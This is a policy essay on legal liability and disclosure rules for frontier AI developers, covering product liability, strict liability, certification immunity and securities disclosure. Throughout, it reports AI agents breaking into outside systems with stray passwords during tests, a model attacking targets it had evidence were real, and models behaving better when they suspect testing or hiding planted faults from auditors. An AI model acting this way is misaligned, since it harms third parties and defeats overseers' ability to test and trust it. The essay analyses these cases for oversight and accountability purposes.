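In a product liability case, the victim tries to prove that the product was defective, not that the company was careless. But in American cases about a failure to warn, the company's actual or constructive knowledge usually matters, as it did in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas*. Wagner cites research showing that most courts and legislatures allowed some version of the state-of-the-art defence, which protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's supreme court rejected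 the defence in an asbestos case, reasoning that the companies that profited from asbestos should pay for the harm it did. Two years later, the court limited that ruling to the circumstances of the case.

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was one, at least for the purpose of letting the case go ahead.

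Frontier developers could benefit from a state-of-the-art defence in a way most manufacturers can't, because they do much of the research that determines the state of the art. If they all stopped developing better tests, many defects would remain undiscoverable and they would remain protected. A developer that invents a better test weakens its own defence and, once it publishes the method, its competitors' too.

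The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would limit the state-of-the-art defence. Courts could consider the state of the art, but a developer that followed it could still be liable if its testing, security or means of controlling the model fell short. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years after releasing a model. If a developer couldn't produce a relevant record, the court could infer that the record would have counted against the developer.

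The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The directive makes that proof easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply with the order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused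 the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The example in the directive's preamble is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules give a developer good reason not to hide a bad test result. They have less effect when the developer never ran the test, because it then has no result to hand over. The claimant would have to rely on one of the other presumptions, perhaps by arguing that the developer broke the AI Act's requirement to evaluate its model.

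The directive keeps a state-of-the-art defence, but the company has to prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew, so a developer can't use the defence for a fault it could have found but never looked for. The directive is stricter than negligence law in this respect, because even a careful developer may be unable to use the defence. If a test finds 80% of faults of a certain kind and misses one, that fault was still discoverable.

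The meaning of "discoverable" is less clear when the test is weak. If an audit finds a hidden motive only 15% of the time, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 20 independent audits would find it, so in a sense anyone who paid for 20 audits could discover it. A court might well decide that the motive was undiscoverable in practice, but a developer shouldn't count on that, because the defence is worded without reference to cost.

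The defence also takes account of knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to update the product counts as control. A defect that nobody could have detected in 2027 may therefore stop being excusable in 2028 if somebody publishes a better detection method while the developer is still running the model. This gives developers a reason to retest old models.

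Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. If the agent used its stray password to break into another company's server, that company would have no claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but, as Kierans and colleagues note, abandoned it in early 2025, so the company would have to rely on national law.

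When nobody could have discovered a defect, the injured person usually bears the loss under both the EU's rule and the American defence. But the EU directive requires the developer to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, so the developer pays in doubtful cases. Member states can also remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

### Strict liability

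Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if nobody could have discovered the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) summarises a model bill that would apply this rule to catastrophes caused by frontier AI models. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by saying the AI had acted unexpectedly. The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

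The table below compares three liability rules for the agent with a 1% chance of a $1 billion fault, assuming that victims win every case they should and that the developer can afford to pay.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it skips the test | Developer's expected cost if it tests | Victims' expected unpaid loss if it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known faults | $0 | $2.2 million | $2 million |
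| Negligence with a duty to test | $10 million | $2.2 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4.2 million | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability both make testing cheaper than not testing, but only strict liability makes the developer pay for the faults that testing misses. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test, even one that no court would have required. Suppose a second test costs $500,000 and would find half the faults that the first one missed, reducing the expected loss by $1 million. The developer would gain from running it under strict liability, but might not run it under negligence if the first test already counted as reasonable care.

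Weil's case for strict liability is strongest for dangers that no test would have found. He argues that negligence "has no purchase" on behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too large. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that has tried to defend dangerous misbehaviour in court by arguing that it was impossible to predict or prevent.

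This answer is good when the developer knew, or should have known, that a large risk remained, but weaker when the developer had good reason to think the risk was small and was wrong. If a model had hurt someone in 2024 because of emergent misalignment, which surprised even safety researchers, a jury that applied negligence law properly would probably have found the developer not liable.

Strict liability does not completely remove the incentive to remain ignorant. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages, and victims still have to prove that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence,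 the developer has to consider that a court might find the publication careless. Under strict liability, carelessness doesn't matter, so the developer loses that reason for caution. The institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they publish the weights, but this wouldn't help a victim who can't identify the model.

Strict liability may also discourage useful products, because a developer pays for the harm its model does without being paid for all the good. For example, a chatbot might be asked about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses such an answer to hurt themselves, it will train the chatbot to refuse far too often. Weil proposes that governments subsidise beneficial AI development, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't make the developer any more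 willing to let the chatbot answer this question.

That objection is weaker against a bill limited to catastrophes, because one answer about a dose won't kill 100 people. But the bill also counts total harm over any 12-month period. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might conceivably contribute to 100 deaths in a year, one at a time, and its developer would then be strictly liable for all of them. A legislature that wanted to cover only disasters would have to count only single events or groups of closely connected ones.

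Undiscovered dangers are also hard to insure against, because an insurer sets its price by estimating how often a loss will happen, and there are no figures for a danger nobody has discovered. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's supreme court doubted that companies could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards" in other companies' products. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among others, unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. An insurer could cover AI losses up to a fixed amount, but somebody else would have to bear the rest.

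A further problem with very large losses is that a company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets and three possible safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns below show what each programme would cost this developer under strict liability, and what it would cost a developer with $50 billion of assets.

| Cost of safety programme | Remaining chance of disaster | Total expected cost with $5 billion to lose | Total expected cost with $50 billion to lose |
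|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $510 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $300 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $250 million |

The smaller developer would choose the cheapest programme, although the most expensive one would reduce the expected harm by $1.8 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better in such cases, because a developer can escape liability by taking enough care. On these figures, that is only partly true. If courts accepted the $50 million programme as adequate, the smaller developer would adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But it wouldn't pay for the $200 million programme, even if that guaranteed it would never owe damages. The larger developer would choose the $200 million programme even under strict liability. The objection therefore matters most for smaller developers, and for disasters large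 enough to bankrupt any developer.

Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm even when nobody could have known about the risk. Once its money and insurance run out, the victims bear the remaining cost, or taxpayers do if the government steps in.

### Protection for certified developers

Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with people who misuse AI. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a telephone, and Ball expects AI to become a similarly basic technology, with uses too varied for any developer to foresee. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for developers and audit them every year. A developer could choose to join one. If it met the standards, victims could not sue it for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

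The protection would not cover harm that a model does on its own. More than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Ball wrote that few people would dispute that a developer is liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers.

Certification would protect a developer from ordinary negligence claims, so the developer could investigate how criminals might use its model, and record what it found, with less legal risk. But the protection has an exception for recklessness. A developer that discovers a serious danger and releases the model anyway may lose the protection, while one that never discovers the danger keeps it. Running a test that the standards don't require could therefore still increase a developer's liability.

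The main objection is that a developer could gain immunity by passing a weak test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would help someone carry out a $1 billion attack, and the certifier's test would detect this ability only 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance is still about 0.9%, so the public has learned almost nothing. Without certification, the developer might have faced about $9 million in expected liability, but now it faces none unless it was grossly negligent or worse. A test could easily miss the ability if the model hides it or the test uses a poor scaffold.

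Developers would also choose their own certifiers, and might prefer lenient ones. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that used it. A company would then have reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, because the company could lose its protection after another client's disaster.

The threat of revocation may not be enough. If each certified model has a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster, a lax certifier could approve 50 of them and still have about a 64% chance of avoiding any disaster. The commission might also hesitate to use a power that punishes careful developers along with careless ones, and Ball himself calls it a blunt instrument. If revocation affected only later harm, the victims of the disaster that revealed the problem would still be unable to sue. It would be safer to make certifiers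 prove, before any immunity is granted, that their tests can catch dangerous abilities deliberately hidden in a model. The immunity should also cover only the dangers they tested for.

A cap on liability would be less generous to developers than immunity. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. They suggest a similar arrangement could encourage AI developers to seek certification. But a low cap brings back the incentive not to test. In the example of the faulty agent, a strictly liable developer whose damages were capped at $200 million would expect to pay $2 million if it skipped the test and about $2.6 million if it ran it. Testing would be cheaper only if the cap were above $270 million, or if developers had to run the test to qualify for the cap.

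Under Ball's proposal, victims of misuse bear the losses from risks that nobody could have known about, and also from risks that a developer missed through ordinary carelessness. If liability is capped, victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the cap. The United States also protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits, but it set up a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines. Ball cites estimates that 85% of the programme's damages go to victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury cases. If certified developers had to pay into a similar fund, victims of an attack that nobody foresaw could at least claim from it.

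## What developers should have to disclose

If developers had to disclose more about their models, customers could take precautions before anyone was hurt, whereas a compensation fund pays people afterward. Investors could also use the disclosures to decide whether to buy. But a developer only partly understands its own model, so it can easily say something false while trying to be honest. It can also say something too vague to be shown false.

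### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each before trading began on 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The October prospectus was a draft, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notices that the information may change and that the SEC has not vouched for its accuracy.

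Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". Nolan also reports a warning about the company's use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to reveal its misalignment.

Few companies warn investors that they may be losing the ability to check their own product. But the warning leaves out how good that ability is now and how anyone would notice a decline. A developer could address both by planting faults in test copies of each new model and publishing the share that its auditors find. If they found 90 of 100 last year and 60 of 100 this year, the ability has declined, at least for faults of that kind. A drop from nine of ten to six of ten could easily be chance.

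The prospectus also covers the four incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems during tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system, changed settings and looked at a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified those affected, suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training. It also said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

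### What securities law requires

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue the company if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out a fact whose absence made the rest misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the error or was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defense.

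Suppose Anthropic had gone public in June 2026 and written that none of its models had ever entered an outside system without permission. The statement would have been false, because the company's stored transcripts contained incidents from January and April, although nobody there would have been lying. If the statement mattered enough to investors, the company could still have been liable for it.

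If a company sold as many shares as Anthropic at the same price, and each was worth $70 when the buyers sued, the buyers could claim up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion in total. The company could subtract any part of the fall in value that it proved had another cause. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

A careful lawyer would therefore change the sentence to "we are not aware of any case in which our models entered an outside system without permission". This is a claim about what the company knows, so an unnoticed incident wouldn't make it false. It could still mislead if the company had never looked for such incidents.

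Fraud claims are harder to win because the plaintiff has to prove that the company intended to deceive or, in most courts, that it was extremely reckless. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, covers statements a company makes to the market at any time, which can include a blog post or a system card if investors rely on it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of the rule on misleading statements makes companies liable for half-truths but not for silence. A developer that publishes no alignment results is therefore safe from that kind of claim, but one that announces that its model passed every alignment test may be liable if it leaves out that the model recognised most of them as tests.

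Both kinds of claim apply only to facts that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how large it would be. A 2% chance that a hidden tendency will force a company to withdraw its main product, at a cost of $100 billion, is clearly material, but the same chance that an agent will wreck a stranger's $1 million server probably isn't, even though it matters to the server's owner.

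Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. This seems right, because investors who dislike the risk can sell their shares, while other people exposed to it have no such way out. But a prospectus works because buyers can sue over it, and a public version would need someone with a similar power to enforce it.

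### When an opinion misleads

Much of what a developer can say about its model is opinion, for example that the risk is low. The leading case on statements of opinion is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later sued it, alleging that some of the drug companies' payments were kickbacks.

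The Supreme Court reasoned that even a sincere opinion can mislead, because investors assume a company has some proper basis for what it writes in a formal filing. If a company wrote that its conduct was lawful without consulting a lawyer, or knowing that the government disagreed, leaving that fact out could make the opinion misleading. The Court added that a company needn't mention every doubt. If one junior lawyer objected and six more senior ones approved, the company could leave out the objection, even if the junior lawyer proved to be right.

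A developer that writes "we believe our models are well aligned" without having run serious tests has the same problem as a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having asked a lawyer. If the developer ran good tests and one new researcher out of 40 disagrees, it probably doesn't have to say so. Leaving out the disagreement of the person who runs the tests is harder to justify. The State of AI, an online publication, raised this difficulty in September, before the prospectus came out, because one of Anthropic's alignment leads had publicly described the danger in much stronger terms than a company would normally use with investors.

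In the October text, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and downplays the danger. From this wording, an investor learns that some people are worried, but not whether the company agrees with them. If the company wrote "We believe there is a serious chance of this", it would be stating an opinion and would need a basis for it.

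An amendment of 2 November contains a better example. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it added wording that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its frontier AI framework. The company said it based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Giving the estimates would have been better still, since "imminently" could mean a week or six months.

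### Warning of things that have already happened

In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that there had been no material changes to the risks it had described. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue, because a company can mislead people by warning that something might happen when it already has. It reached a similar decision in 2023 about Facebook, which had warned that people might misuse its data even though it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

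Anthropic avoided this mistake in at least some places. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also wrote that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

Other warnings are less clear. Anthropic told investors there is "a risk" that AI systems could take harmful actions independently and at scale. A plaintiff could argue that this had already happened, since Claude had attacked real organisations for hours without anyone telling it to choose those targets. Anthropic could answer that four incidents aren't "at scale", and that it described them in the same document. The second point is a good answer because courts read a filing as a whole.

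The same argument can be made about "may decline." With each of Anthropic's recent releases, awareness of being tested apparently influenced more of the model's choices, so measurement has already become harder in one respect. But the company has also built better tests and better tools for reading activations. Without a regular measure, such as the share of planted faults its auditors find, neither Anthropic nor a plaintiff could easily prove whether its ability to measure its models had gone up or down overall.

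### How Anthropic's account of the incidents changed

Anthropic has published two accounts of these incidents. It wrote the first, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), within a week of starting to look. The second followed in September, and Stan (2026) reported it on the 10th in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

| Subject | 30 July | September |
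|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four |
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | A misconfiguration, but also two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation | It did | Its reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it |
| Why an internal research model stopped its attack | It realised the target was real | The same, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns |

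Anthropic reached the second account by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and editing the evidence it was given. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model the results of individual commands without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Readings of the model's activations gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

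Anthropic now accepts that Claude's own statements were not enough evidence for confident claims about its beliefs. In July it knew what the model had written, but it had only inferred that the model believed it and had not yet tested that inference. A disclosure rule could require developers to distinguish what a model wrote from what they infer it believed, so that they write "the model wrote that it was in a simulation" until they have better evidence.

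If Anthropic had waited until September, it would have avoided the error, but the victims would have had to wait too. It would be better to have separate deadlines for reporting what happened and explaining why. Air accident investigators already do this, usually publishing the basic facts within about a month and their conclusions a year or more later.

### OpenAI's ambiguous promise

A developer also makes claims about its own future conduct, and these can be just as hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its frontier AI framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model, including ones against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. If so, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, which requires large developers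 to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's position that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in its tests, which internal experts had confirmed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

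One of the two disputes is about what OpenAI promised. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A company that explains its promise only when it needs the explanation will seem to be choosing the convenient reading, even when it isn't. Drafts from when OpenAI wrote the framework would be much better evidence of what it meant.

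The other dispute is about what OpenAI knew. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were necessary depended on the model's long-range autonomy, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

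OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent was dangerous in biology when it released the model in July 2025, but it added safeguards anyway. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated a lack of evidence that the model was autonomous as a reason not to add them. Either policy might be defensible, since the burden of the safeguards and the quality of the tests may have differed. But readers of its framework should be able to tell in advance which policy applies. Developers should have to state, for every threshold, what they will do if they can't determine whether a model has crossed it.

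In February, California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can adopt almost any plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. If OpenAI is right that its wording was merely unclear, it avoided a duty because its drafting was vague. Regulators could discourage vague drafting by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

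### Reporting how hard the developer looked

Two developers might each report that they tested their agent for misuse of stray passwords and found none. If one ran 50 tests and the other 5,000, the first can rule out only failure rates above about 6%, while the second can rule out rates above 0.06%. A customer can't tell the two reports apart unless they include the number of tests.

A useful report would give the model version, the number of runs, the tools and instructions, how much the developer spent on each attempt, and how often the model seemed to treat the task as a possible test. It would also estimate how often the test detects the fault in models that have it. Developers already have almost all of this information in their files.

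Developers should also list the tests they didn't publish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad disposition, and a badly disposed model would pass any one test 20% of the time. If the developer runs one test and the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the developer runs six independent tests and publishes only one that the model passed, a badly disposed model would have provided at least one pass

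1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time. The chance that this model is badly disposed is then still about 7.6%, though everyone who reads the report will think it is 2%. Medicine had the same problem with unpublished trials, and the United States now requires companies to register most drug trials near the start. A developer could similarly file its test plan with a regulator before it sees the results.

Confidence is harder to report than effort because it partly depends on judgment. But a developer that has an internal estimate should publish it as a range, along with the evidence that would change it. It should also disclose whether staff disagreed widely.

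### Near misses and updates

Two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its transcripts. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it had reached by the end of the month had noticed its break-in. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to discover incidents that the victims might otherwise never have found out about.

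No American frontier AI law required either disclosure. A duty to report near misses would fill this gap, but it needs a threshold. A duty to report every flag would overwhelm a regulator, since Anthropic's wider search alone produced 9.2 million. If developers instead had to report each confirmed case in which a model entered an outsider's system without permission, Anthropic would have filed four reports. A shared definition would also make totals comparable, unlike the 27 and the more than 80 losses of control at issue in California's suit against OpenAI.

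A report on a near miss often changes what the developer should say about models it has already released. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. Anyone relying on Mythos 5's June system card would want to know this.

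American courts disagree about whether a company has to update a statement that was true when the company made it. For frontier models, the law should require a developer to update the system card whenever it learns something that would have changed a rating or a material claim in the card. The developer should keep the old version online with its date, so that people can later check what it said and when.

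### Access for outside evaluators

All these duties rely on the developer's honesty and competence. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that outsiders can't check a developer's claims if they can only send a model questions and read the answers. A model may recognise their tests and behave better than usual.

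For example, Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked. Removing the passages about whether it was being tested raised its rate of covert misconduct from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who couldn't edit the reasoning would have measured 13.2% and could not have known that the rate nearly doubles when the passages about testing are removed.

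Apollo Research and AVERI recommend that outside evaluators get a model's unedited reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. They should also have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Equal access is probably the best of these ideas, because a fixed list will go out of date as methods improve.

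Apollo Research evaluates models for all the leading developers and would benefit from a rule like this. Access also doesn't guarantee that an outsider will find a model's faults. When researchers trained models thoroughly to hide planted faults, tools that read activations didn't help an AI investigator find them. But an outsider with access can at least say whether the developer's published account matches its evidence. The length of access matters too. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, while METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information.

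*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach behind California's SB 53. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, but they may be too late if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the state some power to check it. The report says California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

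In effect, the state has so far trusted developers more than it has checked their claims. The report treats how much detail to require in frontier AI frameworks as one of California's main choices, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests the state should ask for a lot of detail. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

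### Objections to disclosing more

Developers say that publishing some details would help competitors or criminals. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed text that it thought would increase misuse, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. It showed the full text to an internal team that tests its arguments. Publishing test scenarios in full carries another risk, because later models may train on them and learn to recognise the tests.

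These are good reasons to withhold a recipe for an attack or a description of a training method, but not the number of runs, the failure rate or the size of a disagreement among staff. A developer can still give the unredacted text to a regulator or an outside evaluator, and Apollo Research suggests that evaluators could work in isolated, protected environments. The developer alone shouldn't decide what to remove, because it gains from removing embarrassing passages as well as dangerous ones.

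Another objection is that candour invites lawsuits. According to The State of AI, a company that writes about danger the way its staff do gives plaintiffs' lawyers an admission to use against it, but if it plays the danger down, its staff may publicly contradict it. If developers are worse off disclosing risks than staying silent, they will say less, and some will try to learn less.

Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can still prove the same facts by other means. A law on AI incidents could adopt both rules. It should protect the report but still let plaintiffs prove the facts by other means, because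 otherwise a developer could make any awkward transcript unusable as evidence by attaching it to a report.

Finally, more disclosure may only produce more boilerplate. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Reading Anthropic's would take over four and a half hours at an ordinary speed. It filled 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

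A warning of any length is uninformative if a competitor could publish it under its own name. Any AI company could write that advanced systems may take harmful actions, so readers learn nothing about Claude from it. They learn more from a statement only Anthropic could make, such as that four of its models entered outsiders' systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Regulators could get more statements like this by requiring developers to present the main figures in a fixed format in the first page or two.

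### One sentence, written two ways

Suppose the developer whose agent broke out on 14 March now has to describe the problem to its customers and investors. Its lawyers suggest:

> Our agents may take actions outside their intended scope, which could harm customers or third parties.

Its engineers suggest:

> On 14 March our agent entered another company's server with a password it had found. In 1,000 later tests that blocked its task and left a stray password within reach, the version now on sale used the password 31 times. It seemed to suspect it was being tested in 400 of those tests, so we think its rate in real work of this kind is probably above 3%.

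In the lawyers' version, the developer claims to know almost nothing, only that it can't rule out a kind of accident that every developer of agents has to worry about. Before 14 March, that sentence was useless but harmless. After that date it is probably misleading, because the developer knows such an accident has happened and still describes it as a possibility.

In the engineers' version, the developer claims actual knowledge of an event and of 31 test results. It also claims some knowledge of a disposition, but only for one version of the agent in one kind of situation. With 1,000 runs, the true rate in those tests is probably between about 2% and 4.5%. "Seemed" is the right word for the agent's suspicion, because the developer inferred it from the agent's reasoning or activations.

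The last clause is an opinion, and its basis should be in the developer's records. If the agent used the password in four of the 400 runs where it seemed suspicious and in 27 of the other 600, the rates are 1% and 4.5%. That difference supports the opinion but doesn't prove it, because the 400 scenarios may have been less tempting as well as less realistic. If the two rates were the same, the developer would have no good reason to write "above 3%" and should say it doesn't know.

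The developer makes no claim about why the agent does this, or how often customers' work will put it in this position. A plaintiff would still much prefer the engineers' sentence to the lawyers', but so would a customer. A customer whose agents get stuck near a stray password 10,000 times a year would know to expect at least 300 break-ins, and could delete the passwords.
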